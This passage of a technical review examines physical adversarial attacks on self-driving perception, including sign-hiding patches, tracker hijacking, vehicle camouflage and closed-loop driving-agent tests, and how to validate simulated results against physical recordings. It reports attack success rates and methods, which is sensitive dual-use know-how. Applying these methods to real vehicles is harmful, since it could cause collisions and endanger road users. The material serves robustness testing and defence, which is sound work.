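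To test the memory, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had stood. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there. For a speed limit sign, the display showed the new limit as the car passed the spot. For a stop sign, the symbol stayed on until the car had passed. C1 forgot the sign in every trial.

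Wang, Xie and colleagues call this spatial memorisation, because the car keeps the sign in memory until it reaches a certain place rather than for a certain time. A hiding attack therefore has to prevent any lasting detection throughout the approach. One second of clear detection at 40 metres could be enough to keep the sign in memory for the rest of the way.

The researchers also tested patterns made with RP2, SIB and FTE. The cars' software is secret, so they computed each pattern against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and hoped it would also work on the cars. They ran each test three times, driving at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park in similar sunlight. All the cars displayed the ordinary signs in every run.

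Of the 30 combinations of pattern, car and sign, 28 never hid the sign. The other two, both stop-sign patterns on C2, hid it in all three runs. One was an RP2 pattern computed against Faster R-CNN and the other a SIB pattern computed against YOLOv5. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for patterns tested on other models.

Memory can't fully explain this drop. None of the six stop-sign patterns worked on C1, which has no such memory. The patterns fooled only C2, which has it. In many of the 28 failures, the pattern may not have worked on the car's detector at all.

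The low speed also helped the cars. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, which gives its detector five times as many frames in which to find the sign as at 25 miles per hour. With only three runs, no successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, and three successes with one as low as 37%. The paper argues that results without any variation need no statistical test, but these limits can be calculated even when every run gives the same result. The experiment also measured only what the display showed, and no car had to brake for a sign.

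### Success measures for a car with memory

To estimate the effect of such a memory from ordinary detector tests, Wang, Xie and colleagues propose two measures. They divide the detection distance $d$ into $n$ equal stretches and measure the attack success rate $f_i$ in each. A car at speed $v$ that needs $t$ seconds to memorise a sign has $d/(vt)$ chances to do so on the way. The estimated success rates for a hiding attack and for a false sign are then

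$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)},\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

The hiding attack has to succeed every time the car has a chance to detect the object, so its success rates are multiplied, while a false sign has to succeed only once. If each attack succeeds half the time and the car has five chances, the hiding attack works in about 3% of approaches and the false sign in about 97%.

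The researchers applied the first formula to hiding attacks tested within 30 metres of the sign, on the detectors the attacks were computed for. They averaged the results over three speeds and over memorisation times from 0.05 to 1 second.

| Attack and detector | Average success rate over distance | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, YOLOv3 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

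RP2 does badly because it hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Distant bands with a 100% success rate don't improve its result, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing. The formula therefore avoids the main problem with the raw average, which counts frames where YOLOv2 couldn't find the ordinary sign either as successes for RP2.

Including memory reverses the ranking of the SIB hiding attack and the false sign from the same paper. Frame by frame, the hiding attack was about three times as successful, but with memory included it reaches 45.1% and the false sign 87.6%. When the researchers transferred both attacks to six other detectors, the estimates were 12.4% for the hiding attack and 64.2% for the false sign. A technique for making false signs work over a wider range of distances added 22 percentage points to the average success rate but less than 2 points to the SysAA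 estimate, which was already 98.2%.

These percentages are sensitive to the memorisation time, which nobody has measured below one second. At 30 miles per hour, the formula gives RP2 about 15% if the car needs one second and about 2% if it needs half a second. The formula also treats the stretches as independent, so SysHA is too low if a pattern tends to work either throughout an approach or not at all. The measures are useful for comparing patterns, but a tester who has the car's software should run that software on the ordered frames instead.

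### Driving agents in closed-loop tests

The 2023 simulation took the car's missed detections from a table of rates. More recent studies put the adversarial pattern into the scene and let a complete driving agent, software that turns sensor data into steering and braking, react to what its cameras record. Most of these studies try to stop the car or steer it off course rather than hide a stop sign, but they test the same chain of software.

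*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in the CARLA simulator. The agents plan a path or choose the controls directly from camera images. A pattern on the road surface made all three stop and fail to complete the route. TCP failed this way in each of three repeats, but a patch of random noise did not make it fail.

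Patterns meant to steer the cars off course changed the direction that the models of TCP and NEAT chose, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Both agents compare the planned path with the next GPS point on their route and follow the GPS if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched off this rule, the pattern steered TCP out of its lane. NEAT still turned correctly, probably because of its PID controller, which converts the planned path into steering. Wong and colleagues calculate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible at at least 30% of the locations in the town they used.

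The closed loop probably made it easier to stop the cars. A car that stops in front of a pattern keeps the same view of it, so the error can continue indefinitely. This doesn't help a pattern that hides a sign, because the car keeps moving and its view keeps changing. The tests covered only two locations. The researchers also switched off the simulator's lighting on the patterns because it bleached their colours, so the tests don't show how the patterns would perform in sun and shade.

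Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tested whether patterns on pedestrians' T-shirts could make a car stop for a stop sign that didn't exist. They hid the pattern in a picture of a red camellia. The driving agent, SimLingo, describes the scene in words as it drives, so the researchers could check whether it reported a stop sign. They ran each setting ten times.

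| What the pedestrians wore | One pedestrian, standing or walking | Two standing | Two walking with the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pattern | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Camellia without the pattern | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Ordinary shirts | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Walking alongside kept the pedestrians in view for longer, and with the adversarial pattern the difference between walking and standing is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, $p=0.03$). The evidence that the pattern itself had an effect is much weaker, because it stopped the car in only two more runs than the plain flower, a difference that chance could easily produce ($p=0.65$). SimLingo also reported slightly more stop signs with the plain flower than with the pattern. The paper's headline rate of 50% should therefore be reported with the control results, as should a frame-level success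 rate.

Of the 27 agents available to the researchers, only SimLingo stopped reliably at a stop sign and drove on when there was none. They suspect that the others learned to neglect stop signs because the competition penalises running one only lightly. An agent that runs ordinary stop signs can't be used to test a hiding attack, so testers have to run the benign control before they choose an agent.

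In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed the camera images themselves. They tested two agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, on one CARLA route. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The table gives the scores when blur affected every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh.

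| Agent | No attack | Every 11th frame | Every 4th frame | Every frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | 100 | 36 | 18 | 0.13 |
| Interfuser | 74 | 70 | 26 | 1.5 |

A single bad frame in eleven would never make a tracker with $R=5$ delete an object, yet Transfuser's score fell to 36, which matches two collisions with other vehicles. An agent that plans directly from images may lack the tracker's protection. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to a safety controller that limits its actions. Even without an attack, this controller made Interfuser drive so cautiously that it ran out of time.

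The scores for the other two disturbances are erratic. Under strong electromagnetic interference, Transfuser scored 0.26 when every frame was affected, 100 when every fourth frame was, and 22 when every eleventh was. Interfuser scored 100 in several attacked runs, which is higher than its control score. One collision lowers the score by 40 points, and each score appears to come from a single drive, so these differences could be due to the traffic the car happened to meet. Repeated drives with and without the attack would be needed to separate the attack's effect from that of traffic.

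### When the tracker keeps an error alive

A tracker protects a car best when the detector misses an already confirmed object only in scattered frames. It also filters out false boxes that last fewer than $H$ frames. But it cannot check whether a confirmed object is real or in the right place, so it keeps tracking a false or misplaced object just as it would a correct one.

Increasing $R$ from 6 to 40 makes a hiding attack harder, but a false obstacle then stays in the record for 2 seconds after the last false box, instead of 0.3. Increasing $H$ filters out more false objects, but the car also confirms real ones later. At 35 miles per hour, the car covers another 0.8 metres of the critical range with each extra frame. The memory in the commercial cars is an extreme case, since a car that accepts a false sign once keeps it until it has passed the sign.

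Tracker hijacking exploits the tracker's estimate of motion. For a few frames, the attack makes the detector report an object slightly away from its true position, so the tracker estimates that the object is moving sideways. When the detector recovers, the true box may no longer match the predicted one. The tracker then keeps moving the false object along the predicted path for up to $R$ frames, and the real object needs $H$ new detections before it is tracked again. If the estimated speed is 1 metre per second, the false object drifts 0.3 metres with $R=6$ and 2 metres with $R=40$, enough to move it into or out of a car's path.

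*ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack with a monitor on the back of a real car. The attack succeeded in 79% of physical tests on average, across different backgrounds, lighting and angles, while an earlier hijacking method never succeeded. In a simulator running Baidu Apollo, attacks meant to make an obstacle seem to leave the road caused collisions in 72.5% of runs, and attacks meant to make an object seem to enter the car's path caused needless emergency stops in 96.3%. Ma and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the detector's parameters and the tracker's rule for matching boxes.

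The monitor showed the attack for only four or five frames of an ordinary advertisement. Ma and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack on the detector alone must succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to have a significant effect. A test that reports only the share of missed frames would make the hijacking attack look almost harmless.

Ma and colleagues think printed patterns can't do this because the attack requires a changing display. A printed pattern can still shift a box without removing it, as tests by Liang and colleagues showed, and a steady shift could also mislead a tracker. A tester should therefore log the tracker's estimates of the object's position and speed in every frame, and whether the object is still in the record. Comparing the estimates with the simulator's true values reveals errors that counting missed frames would not.

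## Checking simulated results against physical recordings

The simulator's true values describe only the simulated world. To find out whether the detector would miss the same objects in real camera footage, a tester has to film the printed pattern, render the same views in simulation and compare the results. Each comparison uses a matched capture, which is a photograph and a simulated image with the same estimated camera pose.

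### Running a matched comparison

For a stop sign, the procedure has nine steps:

1. Print the adversarial pattern, the plain patch and the random texture at full size, on the same printer and material.
2. Choose a closed site, such as a test track, and remove the altered signs when filming stops. On a public road they could mislead other people's cars.
3. Measure the camera's focal length and lens distortion, fix its exposure and white balance, and save uncompressed frames.
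4. Film the site with the ordinary sign from many positions, and build the simulated scene from that footage.
5. Drive the approach several times with each of the four versions of the sign. Shuffle the order, so that a change in the light doesn't affect only one version.
6. Estimate the camera's pose in every frame and render the same version of the sign from that pose.
7. Run the detector on both images with the same weights, input size and threshold.
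8. Compare the results pair by pair, then by distance and angle.
9. Repeat the recording on another day and with another camera.

Small models are easier to record than full-size vehicles. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) stuck printed decals on die-cast toy vehicles to imitate a drone's view. They point out that an object's size in the image stays the same if the object and its distance shrink by the same factor. But this scaling preserves only the geometry. A small print has fewer dots of ink for each detail of the pattern, and a toy car reflects light differently from a real one.

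Software can estimate the camera's pose by matching fixed points in the background across frames, but the tester needs an independent check. Shrestha and colleagues relied on a printed frame of markers for this, but they reassembled it incorrectly. Its width-to-height ratio came out as 0.55 instead of 1.00, so they couldn't use it. They instead calculated the distance $D$ from the vehicle's known length $L$ and its length in pixels $s$, using $D=fL/s$. With the camera from the earlier worked example, a 0.75-metre sign that measures 38 pixels is 19.7 metres away. A one-pixel measurement error shifts that estimate by about half a metre, but at 45 metres the same error would shift the estimate by 2.7 metres.

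The simulator's coordinates need checking too. Shrestha and colleagues rendered nine markers at known positions and found a constant 40-metre offset between the simulator's object and camera coordinates. After they corrected it, the markers appeared within 0.87 pixels of their predicted positions on average.

The comparison should start with the ordinary sign. If the detector scores it 0.9 in the rendered image and 0.6 in the photograph, a smaller drop is enough for the attack to succeed in the photograph, and a difference in success rates could come from the scene rather than the pattern. *Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) proposes a measure for this purpose, which pairs each real object with its synthetic copy and compares how a perception algorithm performs on the two. The paper demonstrates the measure on rocks in images of lunar terrain.

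Real recordings also differ from each other, which limits how closely any simulation can match them. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) therefore compares real images with other real images to get a baseline in a cone-detection test. A tester can do the same by filming the same approach twice and pairing the frames with the closest poses. If the two recordings agree in 90% of pairs, a simulation that agrees with them in 88% is about as close as can be expected.

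### How AdvScene rebuilds a real scene

Yuan and Zhang validated AdvScene with matched captures. Their system reconstructs a place from photographs using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged, coloured blobs, each with a position, size, orientation and opacity. Software adjusts the blobs until their combined image matches the photographs, and can then render the scene from new camera positions.

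Adding a patch to such a scene is difficult because only one image, the anchor view, shows what the patch should look like. The sign's existing blobs are too coarse for a fine pattern. New blobs can add the detail, but they might float in front of the sign and look right only from the anchor view. AdvScene recolours the existing blobs without moving them and adds small new ones, which it keeps close to a flat plane fitted to the sign's visible face. It also renders the scene from other angles and penalises any change outside the patch.

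Yuan and Zhang used seven scenes for the validation, averaging about 305 images each. The target was a road sign in three scenes (stop, slow and speed limit) and a binder, envelope, book or laptop in the other four. They computed one patch per scene, printed it, attached it to the object and photographed the object from various positions. Then they estimated the camera pose for each photograph and rendered the reconstructed scene from that pose.

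They also tested an overlay, which warps the flat pattern to fit each view and pastes it onto a render of the clean scene. Both methods used the same patch and background. The percentages are success rates.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Reconstructed scene | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
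| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All images | | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The error is largest in the close, oblique views, where the printed patch almost never worked but the overlay predicted success in 59.85% of images. Yuan and Zhang explain that the overlay keeps too much of the pattern's front-facing appearance, which a real patch loses at a steep angle.

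Beyond 3 metres, the reconstruction overestimated success by 17 and 15 percentage points. Yuan and Zhang suspect that errors in the reconstruction and the estimated poses matter more when the object covers fewer pixels. The overlay was closer to the photographs at this range, underestimating success by 11 and 12 points.

The effect of viewing angle also varied oddly with distance. Under 1 metre, the printed patch's success fell sharply beyond 45 degrees, but between 1 and 3 metres it was highest beyond 45 degrees. The seven objects may have contributed unequally to the groups, so part of this pattern may reflect differences between the objects rather than the views. Separate results for each scene would show whether it does.

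### What the 99.30% figure measures

Yuan and Zhang summarise the match as 99.30% consistency, compared with 93.54% for the overlay. For a set of images $B$, they define consistency as

$$\mathrm{cons}(B)=1-\left|\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{ren}}(B)-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{phy}}(B)\right|,$$

where the two terms are the success rates in the rendered images and the photographs. The overall rates of 45.96% and 45.26% differ by 0.70 points, which gives 99.30%.

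Because the formula compares averages, errors in opposite directions cancel. The overlay's errors ranged from 16 points too low to 60 points too high, but it still scored 93.54% consistency. Averaging the consistency of the eight groups with equal weight instead gives about 94% for the reconstruction and 81% for the overlay.

The overall figure also depends heavily on close views. If the eight groups cover all the images, the published rates and totals imply that at most about 12% of the images came from beyond 3 metres. In the earlier braking example, a car at 25 miles per hour has to start braking at least 14 metres from the sign. The validation therefore has little data at those distances, and the reconstruction's largest errors are at the far end of the tested range.

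Even if the simulated and physical attack success rates match exactly, the simulation may not predict which individual views the attack succeeds on. In this invented example, photographs and two simulations show the sign from the same ten poses, and 1 marks a successful attack.

| Pose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
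| Simulation A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Simulation B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Both simulations have a consistency of 100%. But simulation A is wrong in every frame, and on a drive towards the sign it would put the misses at the wrong end of the road. A pairwise measure exposes this. If $s_i^{\text{phy}}$ and $s_i^{\text{ren}}$ are the two results at pose $i$, the agreement over $N$ poses is

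$$a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[s_i^{\text{phy}}=s_i^{\text{ren}}\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Simulation A scores 0% and simulation B 80%.

Some agreement arises by chance. If the success rates are $p$ and $q$ and the results are independent, the expected agreement is $a_0=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$. Cohen's kappa, $\kappa=(a-a_0)/(1-a_0)$, corrects for this chance agreement. It equals 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance. Kappa is −1 for simulation A and 0.6 for simulation B.

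With AdvScene's overall rates, pairwise agreement could be anywhere between 8.8% and 99.3%, so the 99.30% figure is an upper limit. In the front-facing group beyond 3 metres, the limit is 82.53%, so the photograph and the render must have disagreed in at least 17% of pairs. Yuan and Zhang publish no pairwise figure, but the true agreement is probably well above the roughly 50% expected from unrelated results, because the reconstruction follows the photographs closely in most of the nearer groups.

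A tester should report attacks that succeed only in simulation separately from those that succeed only in the photograph, because the first kind means the test exaggerates the threat and the second means it overlooks a real one. For an approach to a sign, the simulation and the recording should also agree on the longest run of frames in which the detector misses the sign, and on where along the road that run occurs.

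The victim in the validation was also an image classifier, and the attack aimed for one specific wrong label. Yuan and Zhang's results for hiding attacks on YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, including those on Waymo's driving scenes, come from renders alone. Nobody has used matched photographs to check whether a scene good enough for the classifier is also good enough for a detector, though it plausibly is. Their renders also use the digital pattern rather than a scan of the print, so they leave out any loss in printing.

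### Full-coverage camouflage on a real car

Di, Cai and colleagues covered a Peugeot 307 in printed adversarial camouflage for *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, a March 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They describe it as the first quantitative test of full-coverage camouflage on a real vehicle.

An earlier project had computed the camouflage pattern for a different car, using the old detector YOLOv3. Di and colleagues fitted it to the Peugeot panel by panel, blended the seams, used image-sharpening software to enlarge it from a design for a 1:24 model, and printed it on matt film. They parked the car facing each compass direction in turn and photographed it from all sides at two distances, and from a rooftop about two storeys up. The 394 daytime images include those of the car without camouflage. The threshold was 0.25.

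| Detector | Ordinary car missed | Camouflaged car missed | Attack gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.87% | 17.00% | +13.13 |
| YOLOv8 | 4.66% | 10.50% | +5.84 |
| YOLO11 | 4.39% | 7.35% | +2.96 |
| RT-DETR | 0.00% | 2.50% | +2.50 |
| SSD | 14.10% | 12.70% | −1.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.60% | 10.40% | −3.20 |

Only the YOLOv5 result is clearly larger than chance. If half of the 394 images show the camouflage and all the images are independent, the 95% interval is about 7 to 19 points for YOLOv5 and about −2 to 8 points for YOLO11. Photographs taken a few steps apart are not independent, so the real intervals are wider.

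Printing and fitting the film took about a week, so the two sets of photographs also differ in light and camera position. Di and colleagues list this among the possible reasons why SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the camouflaged car less often than the ordinary one. They could have reduced the problem by photographing a second, unaltered car beside the Peugeot on both dates.

Their comparison with digital images and a scale model is more surprising. Each cell shows the miss rate without and with camouflage.

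| Detector | Digital images | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0.0% → 2.5% |

Di and colleagues describe the attack as weakening steadily from digital images to the scale model to the real car. The results for YOLOv8 and RT-DETR fit that description. On the scale model, however, YOLOv5 missed the camouflaged car less often than the ordinary one, although more of the boxes it returned were wrong.

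The digital test also ranked the three detectors by attack gain in the reverse of their order on the real car. RT-DETR had the largest gain in the digital test (50 points) and YOLOv5 the smallest (31). Anyone who had used the digital results to choose the safest of the three would have chosen YOLOv5, which the real camouflage affected most.

These differences reflect more than the gap between simulation and reality. YOLOv5 missed 29% of the ordinary cars in the digital images but only 4% of those in the photographs, so the digital views must have been much harder to begin with. The car's shape also changed, and the pattern was stretched and enlarged. A matched comparison would have rendered the fitted pattern on a model of the Peugeot, from the same poses as the photographs.

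In another 200 photographs, taken between late afternoon and dusk, YOLOv5 missed 7.6% of the camouflaged cars, compared with 17.0% by day. Di and colleagues conclude that dim light weakens the camouflage by hiding its fine detail, but they give no evening results for the ordinary car. SSD missed 14.1% of the ordinary cars by day and none of the camouflaged ones in the evening, so the evening photographs were probably just easier.

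They also took 26 photographs from a drone. From above, detectors labelled the car a snowboard, a mobile phone or a bottle. A stronger effect from this angle is plausible because the pattern covers the roof without interruption and the wheels and grille are out of sight. The size of that effect is unknown without counts or drone photographs of the ordinary car.

### Printed tests with few or no numbers

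Many papers support a claim about the physical world with a handful of pictures. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, a patch computed against two detectors at once so that it also works on others. The paper's digital tests are quantitative and well controlled. Averaged over three detectors on a standard photo dataset, mAP was 28.3% with the AdvAD patch, 50.5% with a plain white patch and 56.3% with random noise.

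Zhu and colleagues tested the patch physically in two ways. First, they printed whole pictures that already contained the patch and photographed the prints. This tests whether the pattern survives being printed and photographed, but the patch is never placed on a real object. Second, they placed printed patches in real scenes (vehicles outdoors, people and vehicles together, and people indoors) and compared the detector's output with and without the patch.

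The paper reports consistently high success rates in the physical tests, but includes only example images, without a rate, a distance or a number of frames. It also gives only pictures of its tests in the CARLA simulator, which put patches on the backs and sides of trucks. The examples show that the patch can work in a photograph, but not how often it works or whether it would keep working as a car approached.

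Numbers are just as necessary when a physical test finds no effect. In Shrestha and colleagues' test with toy vehicles, the printed decals never succeeded. The published upper limit on the true success rate is 13.3%, which matches 21 trials without a success at 95% confidence. The simulated rate was 12.1%, so the physical test was too small to contradict it. If the true rate were 12.1%, 21 trials would produce no successes about 7% of the time. Three more failed trials would have lowered the limit below the simulated rate.

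Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, made a physical test easier to repeat by putting a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, so they could switch patterns without moving anything else. They measured YOLOv2's scores at distances from 2 to 9 metres and at angles up to 45 degrees to either side, with a blank screen and random noise as controls.

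The patches that were strongest in the digital test also lowered the scores more at most physical distances. All the patches tended to weaken farther away, but the scores sometimes jumped suddenly, which Bagley and colleagues attribute to the imaging process and the room's lighting. The digital results for other detectors did not carry over to the physical tests. One patch cut DETR's average precision from 100% to 49% in the digital test, but Bagley and colleagues considered their physical results on these detectors too weak to report.

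Showing patterns on a screen is useful for comparing them, but it can't tell you how often a printed pattern would work, because a screen emits its own light and the test leaves out the effects of printing. In the robot-car experiment by Chahe and colleagues, a fixed pattern worked far more often on a screen than on paper.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few recordings

Physical drives are expensive, so a tester may be able to film 40 approaches and simulate a thousand. Researchers who evaluate robots have the same problem. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses it with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a small set of paired results to correct the average of a large simulated set. If $f(X_j)$ is the simulated result for approach $j$, and $Y_i$ is the physical result for one of the $n$ approaches that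 the tester also filmed, the corrected success rate is

$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(X_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big).$$

The first term is the average over $N$ approaches that exist only in simulation. The second is the simulation's average error in the cases the tester could check.

Suppose the attack succeeds in 44% of 1,000 simulated approaches. In another 40 approaches, which the tester both simulated and filmed, it succeeds 16 times in simulation (40%) and 10 times on the road (25%). The simulated success rate was 15 points too high in these pairs, and subtracting 15 points from 44% gives a corrected rate of 29%. The precision of that estimate depends on the 40 pairs.

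| Result in the 40 pairs | Disagreements | Estimate with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation ignored, physical drives only | – | 25% ± 13 points |
| 6 successes only in simulation, 0 only on the road | 6 | 29% ± 11 points |
| 8 successes only in simulation, 2 only on the road | 10 | 29% ± 15 points |

In the last row, the estimate with a thousand simulated runs is less precise than the estimate from the 40 drives alone. Both simulated cases have the same average rates, so we can't tell them apart with a consistency figure like AdvScene's. We need the pairwise results to tell whether the simulation is worth using.

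The method works only if the tester picks the filmed approaches at random. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which applies it to robot manipulation in scenes rebuilt by Gaussian splatting, draws the paired subset at random. Filming approaches where the simulated gain changes sharply, as advised earlier, helps find faults, but those approaches aren't typical and would bias the correction. A tester with 40 drives could choose 30 at random and 10 to look for faults, then use only the 30 in the formula.

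The correction also covers only the conditions in the sample. If all 40 drives took place on dry days, it can't fix the simulation's errors in rain. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) questions the usual assumption that the most realistic simulator is always best for evaluation, and suggests that deliberate differences from reality might sometimes help. For a stop-sign test, pairwise agreement with real recordings is still the most direct evidence that a simulation is useful.

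### What a simulated result can support

Simulation can help a tester rank viewing conditions if the rendering is good enough. Across AdvScene's eight groups, the rank correlation between simulated and physical success rates (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) is 0.86 for the reconstruction and 0.07 for the overlay. The reconstruction therefore separated favourable from unfavourable views fairly well, even where its rates were wrong, while the overlay ranked the worst view as the best. These correlations are rough because there are only eight groups, and they apply to a classifier at short range. Simulation is less reliable for ranking detectors, as the reversed order on the Peugeot shows.

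Simulation can also expose a fragile claim quickly. If a pattern supposedly hides a sign throughout an approach, but in simulation the effect disappears when the sign turns by 20 degrees or the random texture works equally well, the claim needs physical evidence for exactly those conditions. A few hours of rendering can show which drives are worth filming.

Success in simulation doesn't prove that an attack will work on the road. AdvScene's reconstruction predicted about 1.7 times the physical success rate beyond 3 metres, and the camouflage had a much larger effect on digital cars than on the Peugeot. A simulated success rate of 80% is a reason to film the pattern, but the test report should label the rate as simulated until someone has filmed the pattern.

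An attack's failure in simulation is equally weak evidence of safety. In six of AdvScene's eight groups, the printed patch succeeded more often than the overlay predicted. The result also applies only to the pattern tested. Wang and colleagues showed, by redesigning RP2, that a car that stops for one altered sign may still fail to stop for a sign altered with a different pattern.
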